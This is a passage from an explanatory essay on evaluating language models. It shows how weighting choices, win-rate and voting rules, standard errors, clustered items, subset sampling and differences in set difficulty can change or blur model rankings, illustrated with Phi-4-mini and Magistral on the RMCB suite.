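*Pooled over usable responses.* Phi-4-mini scores 4,820/7,739 = 62% and Magistral 5,739/9,616 = 60%. Phi-4-mini leads by a little under 3 points.

A domain average gives each of the five domains equal weight, with the six general sets counted as one domain. The mean over those six sets is 67.2% for Phi-4-mini and 76.4% for Magistral. Averaging that with the four other domains gives Phi-4-mini (97.1 + 49.7 + 31.9 + 25.6 + 67.2)/5 = 54% and Magistral (13.9 + 22.1 + 71.5 + 22.8 + 76.4)/5 = 41%, so Phi-4-mini now leads by 13 points.

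If dropped responses count as wrong answers, the pooled scores over all 10,000 items are 48% for Phi-4-mini (4,820 correct) and 57% for Magistral (5,739 correct). Magistral leads by 9 points because Phi-4-mini lost 2,261 responses and Magistral lost only 384.

Averaged equally across the nine sets other than GSM8K, accuracy is 57% for Phi-4-mini and 64% for Magistral, so Magistral leads by 7 points. Leaving out GSM8K is defensible if an experimental setting, rather than poor arithmetic, caused Magistral's 14% on GSM8K.

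Each of these methods is defensible, but an author who wanted either model to win could choose one after seeing the results and make the choice sound reasonable.

GSM8K decides most of it. If GSM8K has weight *w* and the other nine sets share the rest equally, Phi-4-mini's lead in points is

83.2*w* − 7.2(1 − *w*),

which is zero when *w* is about 0.08. In the set average GSM8K has a weight of 0.10, and Phi-4-mini leads by 60.7% to 58.9%. If the suite had contained three more sets on which Magistral was 7 points better, GSM8K's weight would have fallen to 1/13 and Magistral would have come out ahead. In the domain average, GSM8K's weight is 0.20, which is why Phi-4-mini's lead is so large there.

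The effect of weighting also depends on how dropped responses are counted. Counting them as wrong put Magistral ahead in the pooled score, but averaging the same results by domain puts Phi-4-mini back in the lead, 43% to 40%.

Dropped responses affect the pooled score in a less obvious way, by giving each model its own set of weights. LEXam, a hard set for both models, makes up 7.3% of Phi-4-mini's usable responses and 9.7% of Magistral's, so Phi-4-mini's pooled score gives more weight to the subjects it does better on. Equal-size sampling doesn't prevent this, because the samples are equal only before responses are dropped. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes the general problem of evaluators combining or comparing scores computed over different populations as if they measured the same quantity.

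Correcting for guessing also changes the weights. The correction multiplies every gap between two models by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options, so a gap on a yes/no set doubles, a gap on a four-option set grows by a third, and a gap on GSM8K does not change. When the correction is applied to the seven RMCB sets with a fixed number of options, but not to GSM8K, TAT-QA and LEXam, the set-averaged lead changes from 1.8 points for Phi-4-mini to 1.9 points for Magistral. An evaluator may have good reasons to make the correction but not notice that it also gives the general sets more weight.

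### When the weights matter

In a weighted average, one model's lead over another is Σ *w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of set *i* and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the gap between the models on that set. If one model is ahead on every set, no choice of weights can reverse the order. Qwen3-8B is ahead of Phi-4-mini on all six test sets, by 2 to 23 points, so every weighted average also puts it ahead by 2 to 23 points. The order can reverse only if each model leads on at least one set and the weights shift towards sets where the trailing model is stronger. A reversal is easier when the gaps are large and there are few sets, since each set then has a lot of weight.

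With many test sets and many models, the choice of weights can make little difference. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 prediction tasks in 13 categories of very uneven size. Histone modifications (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA) account for 30 tasks and promoters for 22, while two categories have one task each. It compared an average that counts every task equally with one that counts every category equally. Switching from the first to the second cuts the combined weight of the histone tasks from 30% to under 8% and raises the weight of each single-task category from 1% to the same figure.

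The order of the 40 models hardly changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.988 (1 means identical orderings). The top five models stayed the same, although two of them swapped places. On the team's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average model's score moved by 0.009, which is small compared with the gap of at least 0.3 between the best and weakest models.

The largest shifts came from specialised models with very uneven results. Evo-1-131K, trained only on the genomes of organisms such as bacteria, lost 0.044 when the categories counted equally. In RMCB's measurements, Phi-4-mini and Magistral resemble these specialists more than they resemble the other 37 or so models.

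*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how language models use software tools in long financial tasks, found similar stability. Its overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics, and the six scored by a model grader make up 67% of the weight. Giving those six and the other three half the weight each produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.974 against the original, so almost 99% of model pairs kept their order. The top five models were the same. Using the median of the nine metrics gave an equally close match.

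These two results are good evidence that the choice of weights seldom changes the overall order of a leaderboard much. A correlation over 40 models is high mainly because the strong models beat the weak ones under any weights. The order of two closely matched models could still depend on the weights, and buyers often care about that comparison.

### Equal weights, weights by use, or no single number

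Equal weights are simple and easy to check, and an author who always uses them can't be accused of adjusting the formula to favour a model. They remain the ordinary practice. For example, *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) reports an unweighted mean over seven datasets as its main result. Its method queries other models when a model's early and final answers disagree. Three of the datasets involve reasoning over a given text or linking several facts, and one is maths. The method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on every dataset except the maths one, so giving maths more weight would have reduced the reported average gains of 2 to 3 points.

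Equal weighting requires a choice of whether to treat items, sets or domains equally, and for Phi-4-mini and Magistral that choice changes the lead from 2 points to 13. Ledneva and colleagues justify equal weights for categories by arguing that each category is a unit of biological interest, and that histone modifications shouldn't count for more just because there are more datasets about them. Equal weights for RMCB's domains are harder to justify by subject matter, since "general" is a catch-all.

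Equal nominal weights may also have unequal effects. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a plain average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement, so a saturated set has almost no effect on the ranking. One alternative is the geometric mean, the *K*th root of the product of the *K* accuracies, which reflects proportional rather than absolute gains. On RMCB's ten sets it gives Phi-4-mini 56% and Magistral 50%, because Magistral's 14% on GSM8K lowers the whole product. The geometric mean thus has a hidden emphasis of its own, and it is especially sensitive to a single failed measurement.

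Weights can be chosen to match the intended use. If a clinic gives half the weight to MedQA and splits the other half among the remaining nine sets, Magistral scores 65% and Phi-4-mini 48%. If a bank does the same with TAT-QA, the set of questions about company reports, Phi-4-mini scores 56% and Magistral 43%. The rankings differ because the clinic and the bank need a model for different tasks.

The objection is that nobody knows the right weights precisely, and that a question's subject is a poor guide to its relevance to a particular job. A clinic that wants summaries of patient notes may learn little from board-exam questions, however heavily it weights them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines which public benchmarks provide useful evidence for a given industry. Even a rough judgement of relevance seems better than weighting subjects by how many questions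 each has, such as the number of yes/no questions about citizenship. But the evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, so that they can't be chosen to favour a particular model.

The third position is to report only the separate accuracies. In RMCB, a single average of about 60% would hide that Phi-4-mini is excellent at school maths and close to guessing on medical exams. Ledneva and colleagues found a stable ranking but still conclude that a single score is an unreliable basis for choosing a genomic model.

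*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds a mathematical argument about tasks that have several legitimate answers but are graded by comparing each response with just one of them, drawn at random. On such tasks, the scores of a group of models in two separate runs can never correlate perfectly, so part of the ranking is noise that better models won't remove. Averaging such a task with one that has a single right answer can hide the noise. LEXam's open questions, which involve disputed points of law, are a plausible example of the first kind of task, and GSM8K is a clear example of the second.

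People who have to choose one model will combine the numbers somehow, and a table of ten accuracies lets every vendor quote the row it likes. A sensible compromise is to print the full table with two or three averages, state the weights used in each, and say when the averages rank the models differently.

### Counting wins instead of points

Some evaluators avoid averaging accuracies and count which model did better on each set. HELM uses the mean win rate. On each set, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the final score is the mean of these shares. Among *n* models and over *K* sets,

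*W*(*A*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (number of models that *A* beats on set *i*)/(*n* − 1).

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. They note that, if there are no ties, the mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, an old election rule. With *n* models, the Borda count gives *n* − 1 points for first place on a ballot, *n* − 2 for second and so on down to zero, so a model's points from one dataset equal the number of models it beats there.

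Combining rankings instead of scores prevents any one set from dominating through its scale. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which offers eight voting-style rules for benchmarks, objects that a plain mean treats all metrics as the same kind of measure. *What are the best systems?* (2022) tested this by multiplying the scores on one task by a constant. The rankings on that task, and so the combined ranking, stayed the same, while the error in the mean kept growing with the constant. An evaluator could use such rules to combine LEXam's marks out of 100 with GSM8K's accuracy without assuming that the units match.

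The drawback of win rates is that they ignore the size of each win. Magistral beats Phi-4-mini on six of the ten sets, so its win rate is 0.6 and Phi-4-mini's is 0.4. The 83-point gap on GSM8K counts as much as the 1-point gap on CommonsenseQA 2.0.

#### How a third model can reverse two others

Adding a third model can reverse the win-rate ranking of Phi-4-mini and Magistral, even though neither model's answers change. Compared only with each other, Magistral leads by 6 wins to 4. Suppose a third model scored 60% on GSM8K, 40% on TAT-QA and 24% on LEXam, which is below Phi-4-mini and above Magistral on all three, and beat both models on the other seven sets. Phi-4-mini would then have 4 wins over Magistral and 3 over the third model, or 7 wins in 20 comparisons, a win rate of 0.35. Magistral would have 6 wins over Phi-4-mini and none over the third model, a win rate of 0.30.

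This happens because a model's win rate depends on how many other models it beats, and the newcomer widened the gap between the two only on the sets where Phi-4-mini was better. This can't happen with average accuracy, because each model's average depends only on its own answers.

RMCB's real results come close to a reversal. When Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and EXAONE-Deep-32B join the comparison, the figures are as follows.

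| Model | Set-averaged accuracy | Mean win rate against the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 0.875 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.8% | 0.775 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 73.9% | 0.525 |
| Magistral Small | 58.9% | 0.175 |
| Phi-4-mini | 60.7% | 0.150 |

Magistral's lead over Phi-4-mini has shrunk from 0.6 against 0.4 to a single win in 40 comparisons. One of the wins that helped Phi-4-mini catch up was on GSM8K, where it scored 97.1% and Qwen3-14B scored 96.9%.

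The two Qwen models have practically equal average accuracies, but Qwen3-8B is ahead on seven of the ten sets, often by less than a point, and gets a clearly higher win rate. *The Benchmark Lottery* mentions sorting accuracies into buckets one point wide and giving every model in a bucket the same rank. This helps only partly, because two models 0.3 points apart can still fall on either side of a bucket's edge.

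#### Rank averages in recent studies

Average accuracy and average rank can order closely matched models differently. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ordered 16 models by both measures over eight equally weighted benchmarks. Google's Gemma-3-12B had a higher average accuracy than Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, 73% against 71%, but Ministral had the better average rank, 5.0 against 5.1, where lower is better.

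Most of the difference comes from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, on which Ministral trailed Gemma by 29 points. That gap lowers Ministral's average accuracy by almost 4 points. When ranks are averaged instead, it counts as a loss of 5 places on one benchmark out of eight, which Ministral made up with smaller wins on other benchmarks. The team warn that the order of the models depends heavily on which datasets they included. Both differences are also small compared with the statistical error.

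Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had 15 models extract facts such as tumour type from medical reports from three countries. They combined the results with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ordering that disagrees with the separate rankings on the fewest pairs of models. This method ranked Mistral Small first, while the plain mean ranked Meta's Llama-4 Maverick first, by 0.81 to 0.80. Spaanderman and colleagues concluded that no model had a significant advantage, which is probably the right reading whenever two reasonable methods pick different winners by such small margins.

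#### Arrow's theorem and gaming

The reversal caused by a third model is an example of an old problem in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the outcome. One condition is that the order of two candidates should depend only on how the voters rank those two, and the win rate violates it. Comparing each pair of models by which one wins on a majority of sets satisfies this condition, but can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of accuracies because they use more than rankings, but averaging assumes that a point on one set is worth the same as a point on another.

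*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases in which the difficulty disappears. If the models can be lined up so that every ranking has a single peak and falls away on both sides of it, pairwise majorities give a consistent order, at least with an odd number of voters. The paper checks how often this pattern holds when three of HELM's metrics rank models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. If a suite has the pattern, its evaluators can use majority votes without getting cycles, but they have to check the results to know whether it does.

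Ranking rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to improperly train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. They assume that training on a dataset makes the model win on that dataset and doesn't affect its results on others. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under the median or pairwise majority. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median model would need 44.5 subjects under the mean win rate and 16 under the arithmetic mean.

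A likely reason is that a weak model can gain many points on a task it used to fail, and in a mean those points offset narrow losses elsewhere. With win rates, it gains at most one first place per task, while the leader it has to overtake already beats most rivals on nearly every task. Finding the set of tasks that takes the least training is also computationally hard in the worst case under the win rate, although Gordienko and colleagues caution that a developer may still find a good strategy on a particular leaderboard.

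Their analysis keeps the list of competing models fixed. A developer who can enter several models can also influence the results that way, because each new entry changes the win rates of all the others. The mean win rate is therefore harder to exploit by training on the test questions, but easier to disturb by changing which models are entered.

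## Uncertainty: how many questions and how many sets

Phi-4-mini's set-averaged accuracy on RMCB's training pool is 60.7% and Magistral Small's is 58.9%. Even with the weighting of the sets fixed, a different thousand questions from each set would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give.

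### The error of one accuracy

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Its score on one item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the variance of that score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is the mean of *n* such scores. If the items are independent, averaging divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

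SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At *p* = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 4 points for 100 questions and 1.3 points for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 80% has an interval of about 72% to 88% on 100 questions and 77.5% to 82.5% on 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this use of the formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, as other sciences do.

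The formula is unreliable for small sets and for accuracies near 100%. If a model answers all 50 questions in a set correctly, the formula gives an error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 94% would do this about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of items but advise against it below a few hundred.

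### The error of an average over sets

For a set-averaged accuracy over *K* sets, the variances add up and the averaging divides their sum by *K*²:

SE = (1/*K*) √(Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*)/*n<sub>i</sub>*).

With RMCB's usable responses, this gives 0.50 points for Phi-4-mini and 0.42 for Magistral. The error of an average is much smaller than the error on any one set, because random errors on different sets partly cancel.

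Cutting larger test sets to the size of the smallest increases the standard error of the average. Qwen3-8B's average over RMCB's six test sets has a standard error of 0.30 points. If Khanmohammadi and colleagues had cut every set to 1,038 responses, the number usable in FinQA, the smallest set, they would have discarded 87% of the responses and the error would have been 0.53 points. If the smallest set had only 100 items and the others had been cut to match, the error would have been 1.7 points.

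An evaluator can weight the six sets equally and still keep every item, by taking the plain mean of the six accuracies. But extra items in the large sets make that mean only slightly more precise. FinQA accounts for about 2% of Qwen3-8B's responses and 69% of the variance of its average, so a thousand more financial questions would reduce the error more than ten thousand more legal ones. Cutting the large sets mainly saves computing and grading.

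### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²). If they answer the same questions, this formula usually overestimates the standard error, because both models tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, and those questions don't show which model is better.

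A paired comparison works with the difference on each item, which is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. If *b* is the share of items that only A gets right and *c* the share that only B gets right, the gap is *b* − *c* and its standard error is

SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

Suppose models A and B score 80% and 78% on the same 1,000 items. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance. If only A is right on 6% of the items and only B is right on 4%, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the gap is close to the conventional threshold for significance.

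Pairing two models' scores question by question can change the conclusion drawn from a whole suite. In Miller's invented example, one model leads by 2.5 points on the MATH set but trails by 3.1 points on a coding set and 2.7 points on a multilingual maths set. A reader who counts wins would choose the other model. Once the errors are calculated properly, only the lead on MATH can be distinguished from noise.

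The same reasoning tells an evaluator how many items to use. To detect a true gap of size δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*)/δ²

items, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A gap of 3 points needs about 870 items if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, and about 1,740 if that share is 20%. A gap of 1 point needs nearly 8,000 even in the first case. Miller's own example arrives at 969 items for a 3-point gap, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The assumptions he states for it (evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models) actually give about 730, but they also leave out the extra noise of right-or-wrong grading, so 1,000 is still a reasonable minimum.

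Large tables also risk false positives. Six models form 15 pairs, which makes 150 comparisons on ten sets. If all six models were equally good, seven or eight of those comparisons would look significant at the 5% level on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this over every pair of models, so that a user can't test only the interesting ones. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of the 150 p-values with 0.05/150, the next smallest with 0.05/149, and so on.

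RMCB's published totals don't show which items each model got right, so they allow only the unpaired calculation. But Khanmohammadi and colleagues released every response with its label, and anyone could use these to pair two models on the items both completed.

### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the items are independent. Questions about the same passage or the same legal case are not, because a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. If each group has *m* items and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

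√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 the items behave as if they were independent, and with ρ = 1 each group counts as a single question.

Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error, using Anthropic's models on three sets. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the set was as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in different languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

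LEXam's 4,696 multiple-choice items come from 761 exam questions, since the researchers built several items out of the same statements. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points if the items are treated as independent. With about six items per exam question, a within-group correlation of 0.3 would raise this to 1.2 points, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to 1.8. There may be fewer than 761 independent groups, because the researchers also combined statements from different true/false questions. The safest approach is to group items by the whole pool of statements they were built from, such as all those that share a stem.

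Fan and colleagues estimated their standard errors by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the items and measuring how much the accuracy varies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 385 five-statement items, they report a standard error of 2.37 points, exactly what √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives. The bootstrap therefore seems to have treated the items as independent, and the true standard errors are probably larger if any of the items share material. Resampling whole exam questions would account for this.

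Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew RMCB's LEXam sample from three parts of LEXam, one of which repeats the same stems and statements with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. The sample's 1,000 items can therefore include the same legal question up to four times. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has groups of questions by the same writer, since 55 players wrote most of it, and each player probably had favourite tricks.

Typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, according to a 2026 analysis by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

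### "On these ten sets" and "on tasks like these"

Phi-4-mini's 1.8-point lead over Magistral can support the claim that Phi-4-mini does better on the kinds of question in these ten sets, or the broader claim that it does better on reasoning tasks like these. The two claims need different standard errors.

If the claim is only about these ten sets, the sets are fixed and only the questions within them could have been different. Ignoring groups of related items, the errors of the two averages combine to √(0.50² + 0.42²) = 0.65 points. The lead is almost three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were included.

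For the claim about tasks like these, the ten sets are themselves a sample, and each set contributes one observation, the gap between the two models. In points, Phi-4-mini's leads are

+83.2, +27.5, −39.7, +2.8, −5.2, +1.2, −8.4, −13.3, −9.4 and −20.3.

Their mean is 1.8. Their standard deviation is

*s* = √(Σ(*d<sub>i</sub>* − mean)²/(*K* − 1)) = √(10,003/9) = 33.3 points,

and the standard error of the mean is *s*/√*K* = 33.3/√10 = 10.5 points.

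| Claim | What could have been different | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini is better on these ten sets | The questions in each set | 0.65 points | +0.6 to +3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini is better on tasks like these | The questions and the sets | 10.5 points | −22 to +26 |

The interval in the second row uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten observations give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval is so wide that the results don't show which model is better at reasoning tasks in general.

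Adding questions to each set would barely reduce the 10.5-point error, because random variation in the questions accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance behind it. Almost all the rest comes from real differences between the sets, so a substantial reduction would require more sets. Spreading the same 10,000 questions over 40 sets of 250 would reduce the error to about 5 points, provided that the new sets varied as much as the old ones.

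One objection is that researchers don't choose question sets at random. They pick sets that are well known, free to use and easy to grade, and there is no list of all reasoning tasks to draw from. Some of RMCB's sets are also similar to each other, such as ARC and OpenBookQA. One of the ten gaps, the 83 points on GSM8K, may come from a fault in Magistral's settings. Without that gap, Magistral leads by 7.2 points with an error of 6.1, which is still too uncertain to show that Magistral is better.

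The objection is right that 10.5 points is not a margin of error like an opinion poll's. But the questions within a set aren't a random draw either. LEXam's come from one law faculty, and Miller's infinite population of questions is a useful fiction. That fiction is easier to accept for questions than for sets, because one can imagine the same people writing another thousand GSM8K problems, while it is unclear what an eleventh set "like these" would be. The larger figure is best read as a warning about how strongly the result depends on the choice of sets. The warning applies to any claim that one model "reasons better", though an evaluator who cares only about the ten tasks can ignore it.

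### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper by Google researchers, argues that a method can seem superior because it happens to suit the tasks a field has adopted. The researchers tested this on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using results from about 55 models. They ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

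Rankings also depended on the choice of tasks in other suites. On a suite of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with their ranking on the whole suite, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, leaving out one task could change which model ranked first.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The SuperGLUE comparison covered only top-performing models, and a small change in any score can alter the order of models with similar scores. The counts don't show how much of the reshuffling came from differences between tasks and how much from having too few questions.

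RMCB allows the same exercise for Phi-4-mini and Magistral, whose scores on most sets differ by far more than the sampling error. A team that ran only five of its ten sets could have reported either model as better in good faith, depending on which five it chose. Of the 252 possible selections, Phi-4-mini has the higher average in 141 and Magistral in 111. Phi-4-mini leads in all 126 selections that include GSM8K, but in only 15 of the 126 that don't.

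### How small a subset still ranks models

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so several teams have proposed much smaller subsets, some with as few as 10 questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether such subsets rank models in the same order as the full benchmark.

The study used existing results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It compared four methods of selecting questions with two kinds of random sampling, at sizes from 10 to 1,000 questions. In each of 50 trials, the study split the models at random into two groups. The selection methods could use the first group to find the most informative questions, and the study then measured how well the chosen questions ranked the second group.

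The measure is the smallest score gap between two models on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, even the best method needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. Ten random MMLU questions needed a gap of 20 points. At about 250 questions, random sampling had caught up with the more sophisticated methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method needed a gap of 2 points or less.

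Anchor Points groups similar questions and picks one to represent each group. It was the best method at 10 questions but the worst at 1,000, probably because the groups became very uneven. Nearly half of them contained a single question, while the largest tenth of groups held half the benchmark.

Models with similar scores remained hard to rank. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, which was 51% of the pairs. With 1,000 questions, most methods still couldn't reliably rank models less than about 2 points apart, which was 21% of the pairs.

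The 250-question figure and Miller's 1,000 are based on different standards. Ranking a pair correctly 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas detecting the gap 80% of the time in a significance test requires 2.8, and therefore about 11 times as many questions. A subset of 250 is good enough for a quick check during development but too small to support a published claim that one model beats another by 2 points. The study also treats the full benchmark's results as correct, so it can't show whether the benchmark itself ranks models correctly.

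### Repeated tries

Accuracy from one try per question also leaves it uncertain how consistently a model answers each question. One model might always get the same 80% of the questions right, while another has an 80% chance on every question. Both would score about 80% on a single run. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores 0.8⁴, or about 41%, on average.

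Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the second part. In his example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two tries per question cut the total variance by a third, four tries cut it by half, and no number of tries can cut it by more than two-thirds.

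Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which Miller advises against. In the same example, with yes/no questions, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly becomes certain to get it right, and one with a 40% chance becomes certain to get it wrong. The randomness becomes a fixed difference between questions, which repeated tries can't average out. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) points out that reruns at a temperature of zero may still differ, since differences in hardware can also change a model's output.

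*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models from leading companies answered them repeatedly.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on all four tries, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 8 to 80 points.

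If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 85.8%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because mistakes are grouped this way, the strict scores are based on about 136 families, with an error of around 3 points for each model. The same kind of grouping makes LEXam's items less informative than their number suggests.

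Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% is probably lower than these models would score on easy questions in general. The strict score is still more relevant than the 97% to a hospital or bank that would run a model on the same kind of case thousands of times.

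## Difficulty: why accuracies on different sets are not on one scale

In RMCB, Qwen3-8B scored 97% on GSM8K and 46% on LEXam. These scores would show that the model reasons better in maths than in law only if some reference group found the two sets equally difficult, the formats and grading were comparable, the model had not seen more of one set's questions than of the other's during training, and each set represented its field.

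### Four premises and what is left of them

The premise that the sets are equally difficult fails most clearly. A bright middle-school pupil could solve GSM8K's problems, while Fan and colleagues took LEXam's questions from Bachelor's and Master's courses in law. A Swiss judge would probably score close to 100% on GSM8K and lower on LEXam, but this would not show that she reasons better in maths than in law. Almost any test-taker would, like Qwen3-8B, score higher on GSM8K than on LEXam.

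The formats differ too. A GSM8K answer is one number, whereas RMCB's LEXam sample mixes essay questions with multiple-choice items. Changing only the number of options can almost halve a model's score on the same law questions. If the responses that Khanmohammadi and colleagues discarded count as wrong, the two scores become 30% and 93%.

GSM8K has been on the web since 2021, so its questions may have leaked into training data. LEXam's exam papers were also on a public website, but its multiple-choice questions were recently made by recombining statements from those papers, so a model is less likely to have been trained on their exact wording.

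Neither GSM8K nor RMCB's LEXam sample represents its whole field. GSM8K covers only school arithmetic, and more than half of the LEXam sample comes from one course on Swiss law. Qwen3-8B scored 68% on LegalBench, RMCB's other legal set, though nearly all the questions there are yes/no.

These objections apply less to comparisons between models. Phi-4-mini also scored 97% on GSM8K but only 26% on LEXam, a gap of 71 points, compared with 51 for Qwen3-8B. The two sets don't have to be equally difficult for this comparison, because both models faced the same questions, prompts and grader. It supports only the claim that Phi-4-mini's accuracy drops further than Qwen3-8B's between these two sets, and even that is fragile, because the gaps become 68 and 64 points when discarded responses are counted as wrong.

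### Easy and hard sets within one field

The people who build a question set choose how hard to make it, so a field has no single level of difficulty. Medical question sets vary widely in difficulty. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview on the US MedQA questions. The later model o1 scored 45% on a 10% sample of MedXpertQA's own text questions. MedQA's questions have four options and MedXpertQA's text questions have ten, but this explains little of the gap, since the scores corrected for guessing are 0.95 and 0.39.

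The low score is largely a result of how the team built the set. They collected 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialist board exams and similar sources, then removed the easy ones. Eight language models attempted each question, and the team dropped any that one of the weaker models got right on all four tries. They also used records of how people had answered. For each question they computed the Brier score,

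*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *N* is the number of options, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people who chose option *i*. Suppose that 40% of people answer a four-option question correctly. If the rest spread evenly over the wrong options, *B* is (0.36 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.12. If 50% fall for the same wrong option and 5% choose each of the others, *B* rises to 0.15. A question with one tempting wrong answer therefore counts as harder, although the same share of people got it right.

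After further checks, 4,460 questions remained, a little over half of them without images. Neither a score of 45% on questions selected this way nor one of 96% on MedQA measures a model's general medical ability.

How much harder one maths set is than another depends on who takes the test. People find competition problems, like those in MATH, much harder than the school arithmetic in GSM8K. Yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 97% on GSM8K to 94% on MATH, where more than a quarter of the test problems have the highest of five difficulty ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, got only 64% on HARP's hard problems when given no answer options.

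With a different pair of sets, the order of maths and law can reverse. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found that six models averaged 42% on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU and 64% on professional law questions. A reader who treated these scores as measures of ability would conclude that language models reason better in law than in maths. Nothing about the two fields rules out such a result, but the evidence for it here is thin. There were only about 17 questions per subject, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored just 29% overall, which suggests that the procedure didn't suit it.

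### Human reference scores

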